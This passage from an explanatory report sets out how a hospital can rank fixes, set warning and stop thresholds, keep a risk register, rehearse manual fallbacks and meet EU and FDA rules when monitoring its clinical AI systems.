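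Nuclear regulators use both approaches. As Touzet and colleagues describe, a plant must first pass fixed tests. Its designers must show, under pessimistic assumptions, that it would withstand certain severe accidents, such as a major break in a cooling pipe, however unlikely those accidents are. PRA then covers thousands of other accident sequences. It gained influence after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which equipment failures and human errors interacted in ways that were hard to predict with the fixed tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines the probabilities from PRA with engineers' judgement. The US Navy does not accept probabilities as evidence when it certifies submarine hulls, because nobody can verify them.

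Touzet and colleagues want the same mixture for advanced AI, with firm guarantees against the worst harms, but they concede that nobody can yet provide these for current models. The hospital has an easier task because software outside the model can provide the guarantee. For example, the indexing software can reject unapproved documents.

The hospital can use its numbers to rank precautions, but not to declare the system safe. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can give very different estimates of the total damage and still rank the same precaution as most helpful. Because any model leaves out some scenarios, its total may well be too low.

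### Choosing between three fixes

The hospital can set priorities with three rules:

- Where the harm is irreversible, put severity first. If one fault or one person could set off a death or permanent injury, add a control without waiting for a probability.
- Otherwise, choose the fix that removes the most risk for its cost.
- If a plausible change in the estimates would reverse the order, find out more before deciding, provided that the information costs less than a wrong choice.

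Suppose the flood of false alerts has begun, so the risk of a wrong prescription after an alteration is 0.012 a year. The hospital is considering three fixes, whose costs and effects are invented for this example.

| Fix | Change in the tree | Risk left | Risk removed | Staff days a year | Risk removed per 100 staff days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second pharmacist approves every edit | Alterations fall from 0.05 to 0.01 a year | 0.0024 | 0.0096 | 60 | 0.016 |
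| Software compares all doses with the national guidelines every night | Missed changes fall from 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.0030 | 0.0090 | 30 | 0.030 |
| Engineers correct the sensors and retest the alert model | Missed changes fall to 0.4 and accepted doses to 0.3 | 0.0030 | 0.0090 | 45 | 0.020 |

The hospital should add the second approval before making the other fixes, even though it would come last on cost alone. A fatal overdose is irreversible, and one stolen password is currently enough to put a wrong dose in the library. Aviation rules similarly require an airliner to be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The hospital should set cost aside in this way only for the gravest harms, or it will use up the whole budget.

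The three reductions add up to 0.0276, more than twice the total risk, because the fixes overlap. The team therefore has to rerun the tree after each choice. With the second approval in place, the risk is 0.0024, and either of the other fixes would reduce it by 0.0018. That works out to a reduction of 0.006 per 100 staff days for the nightly comparison and 0.004 for correcting the sensors, so the comparison seems to be the better next fix.

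But this tree counts only wrong doses. Correcting the sensors would also help nurses reach deteriorating patients in time, because they would no longer be busy with false alerts. If the hospital considers the two harms equally serious, correcting the sensors matches the higher-ranked fix once it prevents another 0.0009 cases of serious harm a year, or about one case every 1,100 years. Such a small effect could change the ranking, so more information could be worth having.

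The estimate of how often attackers alter guidelines has the largest effect on the total, but much less effect on the choice of what to fix first. Even if alterations were four times as common, correcting the sensors would be as worthwhile as the comparison if it prevented 0.0036 cases of late treatment a year. Spending a day reading the hospital's own incident records would therefore be more useful than studying the attack rate. If staff find that ignored alerts have already contributed to a patient's harm this year, they should correct the sensors next, whatever the attack rate. If they find nothing, the choice remains uncertain, because a few months of records cannot rule out such a small rate of harm, and the hospital could start with the cheaper comparison.

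The hospital also needs to decide when to stop adding fixes. Many safety regulators ask for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the effort and expense of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With all three fixes, the risk from altered guidelines would be 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0003 a year. A fourth fix could remove no more than that, so the next 100 staff days would probably do more good on the quiet ward, where a patient can deteriorate for hours between readings.

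## Setting controls, warning thresholds and dates for review

The hospital now knows which fixes to make first, but a fix helps only if somebody carries it out, notices when it stops working and reviews it when the system changes. The hospital tracks these tasks in a risk register, a list with one entry for each finding worth acting on.

### Three entries in the register

Each entry lists an owner, a control, a warning signal, its thresholds, the action to take at each threshold and an expiry date. The owner should be a person rather than a department, because everyone in a department can assume that a colleague is watching. The owner should also have a deputy for nights and holidays. On the expiry date, the hospital stops relying on the evidence behind the entry. People will ignore this date unless it has a consequence, so an expired entry goes to the hospital's medical director, who has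 a week to renew it or restrict the system.

These three entries are invented.

| | Drift | Compromised data | Cascading failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | New oxygen sensors make the alert model miss patients | Someone alters a dose in the guideline library | Provider A fails, and its traffic overloads Provider B |
| Owner | Deputy chief nurse | Chief pharmacist | Head of IT operations |
| Control | Engineers compare old and new sensors before each ward changes over | A second pharmacist approves every edit | Circuit breaker, and reserved capacity at Provider B |
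| Warning signal | Patients who deteriorated without an alert, among the last 30 who deteriorated | Nightly comparison of doses with the national guidelines | Provider B's response time |
| Review threshold | 10 | The national guideline has changed but the library has not | Over 5 seconds for 10 minutes |
| Action at review | Engineers check the sensors within two days | A pharmacist updates the document within a day | Only urgent patients get summaries |
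| Stop threshold | 15 | Any dose that differs without an approved reason | Over 20 seconds for 5 minutes |
| Action at stop | Nurses score every patient by hand, and the scheduler ignores the model | The assistant stops answering questions about doses | Doctors search the guidelines without a language model |
| Expiry | Six months, or the next change of sensor | Three months, or any change to the indexing software | Three months, or a change to either contract |

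At launch the alert model missed one in five patients who deteriorated, so six misses among 30 such patients would be normal. Ten or more would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so ten misses justify a closer look but not a shutdown. At 15, nurses stop treating a low score as reassurance, but the hospital leaves the alerts on because the model still catches half of these patients.

### False alarms and delay

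Two thresholds let the hospital investigate early while the system keeps running, and switch to the fallback only when there are stronger signs of trouble. If it had only one, it would have to choose between stopping its systems too often and reacting too late.

The guideline assistant answers 200 test questions every night. Suppose that on a normal night an average of one answer that used to be right comes out wrong by chance, and that a harmful change to Provider A's model raises this average to five. If the counts vary randomly around these averages (a Poisson distribution), the hospital can expect the following.

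| Wrong answers needed for an alarm | False alarms | Average time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 a year | 1.1 nights |
| 5 | 1.3 a year | 1.8 nights |
| 7 | One in 33 years | 4.2 nights |

Three wrong answers is a reasonable threshold for review, since a pharmacist can read them in a few minutes, and seven is a reasonable threshold for stopping the assistant. But a changed model may get the same five questions wrong every night and never reach seven. The hospital should also stop the assistant if the count reaches three on three nights in a row, which would happen by chance only about once in six years.

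The stop threshold also depends on how good the fallback is. If an unnecessary stop does harm C, and leaving a faulty system running until the next check does harm H, stopping is better once the probability of a fault exceeds C ÷ (C + H). Doctors can manage without the assistant for a day, so H might be 19 times C, and the hospital should stop it at a 5% probability. Losing the alert model is much worse for patients, and if H is only three times C, the hospital should keep it running until the probability reaches 25%.

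Too many alarms also wear people out. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes two American hospitals where an early-warning score produced about 175,000 alerts. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the score had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. By contrast, a sepsis model in San Diego sent each nurse fewer than two alerts a month, and nurses usually accepted them. Those alerts were about patients, but teams that monitor models can tire of alarms in the same way.

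### AEGIS, a system for sorting model updates

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built similar thresholds into software that decides what to do with each update of a medical model. AEGIS makes two separate judgements: whether the new version is good enough to release, and whether the version already in use is still safe. It tests every new version on the same fixed set of patients, whom nobody uses for training. For a model that detects sepsis, the rules were:

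- Reject the new version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
- Send it to clinicians for review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723.
- Approve it on condition of closer monitoring if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70. This score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests of 34 inputs.
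- Otherwise approve it.

A separate alarm goes off if the version in use does badly on the newest patients or the drift score passes 0.90.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity of new version | Drift score | Decision | Alarm about version in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from the original hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.41 | Conditional approval | No |
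| 7 | Clean, but with the second hospital's data mixed into training | 0.702 | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with badly distorted values | 0.697 | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean | 0.824 | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

Round 8 should worry a hospital because AEGIS approved a new version that was slightly less sensitive than the one it had just sent to clinicians. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that simpler rules without the alarm would have sent the new version to review. They defend the approval by arguing that a risk to the version in use makes a replacement more urgent. But that holds only if the replacement copes better with the new data, which a fixed test set from before the shift cannot show.

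The researchers designed rounds 6 to 10 to trigger particular decisions, so those rounds show only that the rules work as written. A better test used real differences between the two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, the drift scores separated the hospitals almost perfectly, but none reached the 0.30 threshold. At 200 patients, 11% of the second hospital's batches reached it, and at 500 all of them did. None of the 100 batches of each size from the original hospital caused a false alarm, although the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. The invented hospital treats 1,000 patients a month, so it would need about two weeks of data for each check, or a lower threshold.

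A second trial, on a model that outlines brain tumours in scans, shows that a small change in a threshold can reverse several release decisions. AEGIS released five of twelve updates and rejected the last five because each had to match the latest released version's score of 0.742. The first of those five scored 0.723. The researchers calculated that a tolerance of just over 0.019 would have reversed all five rejections.

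Both trials used stored data and illustrative thresholds. The sepsis model drew on measurements from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so it was not really predicting anything in advance. The drift score measures inputs one at a time and does not use outcomes, so it would miss the invented anti-clotting drug. The researchers did not measure how much work the reviews would create for staff. The separation of the two judgements is worth copying, but the trials do not show that AEGIS would make patients safer.

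### Recalibrating, retraining, going back or withdrawing

When a signal crosses a threshold, the owner first has to find out what changed, because each remedy suits a different cause.

- Recalibrating corrects the predicted risks without changing which patients rank highest. It suits a change in the outcome rate. If 8% of patients deteriorate during an influenza season instead of 5%, the odds rise by a factor of (0.08 ÷ 0.92) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 1.65. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.41, or a risk of 29%.
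- Retraining suits a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, such as the anti-clotting drug, provided that the new records are correct and numerous enough.
- Returning to an earlier version suits a fault that arrived with an update. The old version must still fit the present data, and one that predates the merged kidney codes would not.
- Withdrawing the model suits a serious fault that nobody can explain, or a model that no longer does better than the fallback.

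The hospital should leave recalibrating and retraining to the alert model's supplier, because changing a medical product can make the hospital legally responsible for it.

Some teams retrain a model automatically whenever a drift alarm goes off, which can hide a fault upstream. Suppose engineers have adjusted the oxygen sensors too far, so they read low. The retrained model adapts to the low readings, the alarm stops, and nobody repairs the sensors. Nurses continue to act on wrong numbers. When someone finally corrects the sensors, the model's predictions become wrong again.

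Automatic retraining can also train a model on poisoned data that the usual performance checks miss. Afdideh and colleagues suggest keeping earlier approved versions running in the background, because a sudden disagreement between versions about one group of patients could reveal the tampering. They have not tested this. Meanwhile, a person should trace a sample of the new records to their source before approving each retraining, and the retraining software should have no access to the fixed test set.

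### When a change cancels old evidence

Evidence that a system is reliable may no longer hold after the system changes. Pan and colleagues therefore expect the team to record every change to a model, prompt, tool, data source or way of working, and to retest whatever the change affects.

Suppose the contractor adds a sentence to the assistant's prompt asking for answers of under 100 words. The hospital can still rely on its evidence about who can alter a dose, but not on its tests for missing kidney warnings, because shorter answers leave more out. The thresholds may also be out of date, since the figure of one wrong answer on a normal night was measured with the old prompt.

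Each register entry should therefore list the versions it depends on, and each change request should list the entries it affects. Nobody installs the change until the owners of those entries have decided which evidence is still valid. The hospital cannot do this for Provider A's model, because Provider A changes it without the hospital's permission. Instead, the nightly test has to serve as notice of a change, and the entry expires as soon as the test detects a new model.

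Retesting covers effects that somebody expects. Some events should also send the analyst back to the map to look for effects that nobody expected:

- staff connect a new system or data source, or use an old system for a new kind of patient;
- a signal reaches its stop threshold, or its review threshold three times in a quarter;
- a control fails in a drill;
- an owner leaves, or a supplier changes hands;
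- an incident occurs that no entry foresaw, whether at the hospital or at another customer of the same supplier.

Engineers learn from incidents through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Suppose a doctor reports that the assistant omitted a kidney warning. Staff save the question, the answer and the version of every component, and the team looks for the FMEA row that should have predicted the omission. If the row is missing, the team adds it and looks for other failures it overlooked for the same reason. If the row exists, either its score was too low or its control failed. The team later compares omissions per 1,000 questions before and after the repair.

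### Rehearsing the fallback

Most of the hospital's stop actions rely on staff doing the work themselves, which they may no longer do well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths 28% of the time before AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall, but the result is a good reason to test how well staff work without AI, as well as testing the software.

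In a drill at the hospital, the nurses on one ward score patients by hand for two hours and see no alerts. The model keeps running in the background, and a doctor who watches its scores steps in if the nurses miss someone in danger. Afterwards the hospital checks how many of the high-risk patients the nurses found, and how quickly. Some drills should take place at night and include nurses who joined after the launch, since they may never have scored a patient by hand. Bed managers also need to practice placing patients without a proposal.

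After a worldwide outage of Claude on June 2, 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) advised companies to tell users when a service has switched to a fallback such as keyword search. It also suggested that companies avoid the work of testing a second model by getting the same model from a different host, though a fault in the model itself would affect both hosts.

### Why monitoring lapses

People who know that models degrade do not always check them. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), 21 specialists in medical AI, most of them in the United States, described how hospitals look after their models. Nearly all knew about drift, yet none described a well-funded, structured programme for monitoring it. They usually discovered failures by chance. In one hospital, a laboratory system produced wrong results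 for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

The interviews suggest that each group had a reason to leave checking models in use to another group. A machine-learning researcher doubted that it was a researcher's role, and others thought IT departments were too busy keeping old software running. That leaves the doctor who sees the output, and a legal expert compared relying on doctors to a football team that sends "everybody off the field except the goalie". Trained engineers also left for better-paid jobs, taking their knowledge of the models with them.

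Owens and colleagues go further and argue that hospitals can benefit from not knowing, because they are not always liable for harm they never detected. The interviews support this less firmly, because the people interviewed knew about the risks and put speed first, which a lack of money or time could also explain. The sample was small, and the researchers found some participants through personal contacts. Amusa and colleagues' review is consistent with the interviews, however, since few of the published accounts of prediction models in hospitals describe continuing monitoring.

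One participant proposed copying the rule for American hospital laboratories, each of which must appoint a director who is responsible for its tests. The director can delegate the work but must still file the reports. This would fix the lack of accountability only if the director also had the staff and the authority to stop a model.

An organisation can name an owner and fill in a register without making anything safer. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that an earlier safety analysis had missed the danger, partly because the people responsible assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the analysis as paperwork. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes what organisations do in the name of safety from what actually protects people. A form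 signed in the name of safety can make managers feel safer even if it protects no one.

### How an outsider can tell

An inspector or a patient's representative cannot judge the analysis by its length. A few requests reveal more:

- Ask what the hospital did differently because of the analysis. A working one has delayed a launch, cost money or annoyed somebody.
- Choose a software version from the register and compare it with the one now running.
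- Ask for the last time a signal crossed a threshold, and what happened in the next hour. If no signal ever has, the thresholds may be too loose.
- Telephone an owner at night.
- Ask a nurse what to do when the alerts stop, without warning the managers first.
- Look at the review dates. If every entry has the same one, somebody probably updated them all just before an audit.

None of these checks is conclusive, and a hospital that knew the list could prepare for all of them. Comparing versions is the hardest to fake, because the result comes from the running software.

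### What the law requires

As of December 2026, most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The law firm Cooley (2026) includes medical devices in the second group, so that group probably covers the alert model. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives suppliers some reason not to improve old models. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

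Once the duties apply, suppliers will have to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, this monitoring includes the system's interaction with other AI systems where relevant, so it could cover the loop between the alert model and the bed scheduler. The European Commission must publish a template for the monitoring plan by September 2, 2027.

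The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the duties that hospitals will have. They must monitor the system according to its instructions and assign competent people with the authority to act to oversee it. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months is too short to reveal slow drift, so hospitals should keep the logs longer where data protection law allows. Until these rules apply, manufacturers must still monitor their products under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation.

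The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals mainly with manufacturers. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe the changes it plans to make to an AI device, and how it will test them, before the device goes on sale. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's guidance is not legally binding.

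US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's incident database therefore cannot show drift. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. In December, Yesil (2026) reported in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the agency had ordered a system for monitoring them after release.

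For generative AI, the FDA has so far published only a discussion paper, in August 2026. The paper sets no policy but raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the product built on it, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Given what Owens and colleagues heard about monitoring in hospitals, that would be risky unless somebody had a clear duty to monitor the devices.

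### Carnegie's proposal for critical infrastructure

The hospital also depends on electricity, water and telephone networks, whose operators are adopting AI too. *Load-Bearing*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), points out that AI and the power grid depend on each other, because AI helps to run the grid and its data centres need power from it. As AI takes over work from people, fewer people will be able to step in or reverse a decision.

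Pendleton and colleagues propose that US governments and companies now apply to AI the established practices for making critical systems resilient, before it becomes too expensive to change course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The comparison is a good argument for keeping manual controls and people who can use them, because both are hard to restore once an operator has given them up. It does not show how much spare capacity is worth paying for. An electricity company could start with a version of the hospital's drill, in which its operators run part of the network without the AI system for two hours.
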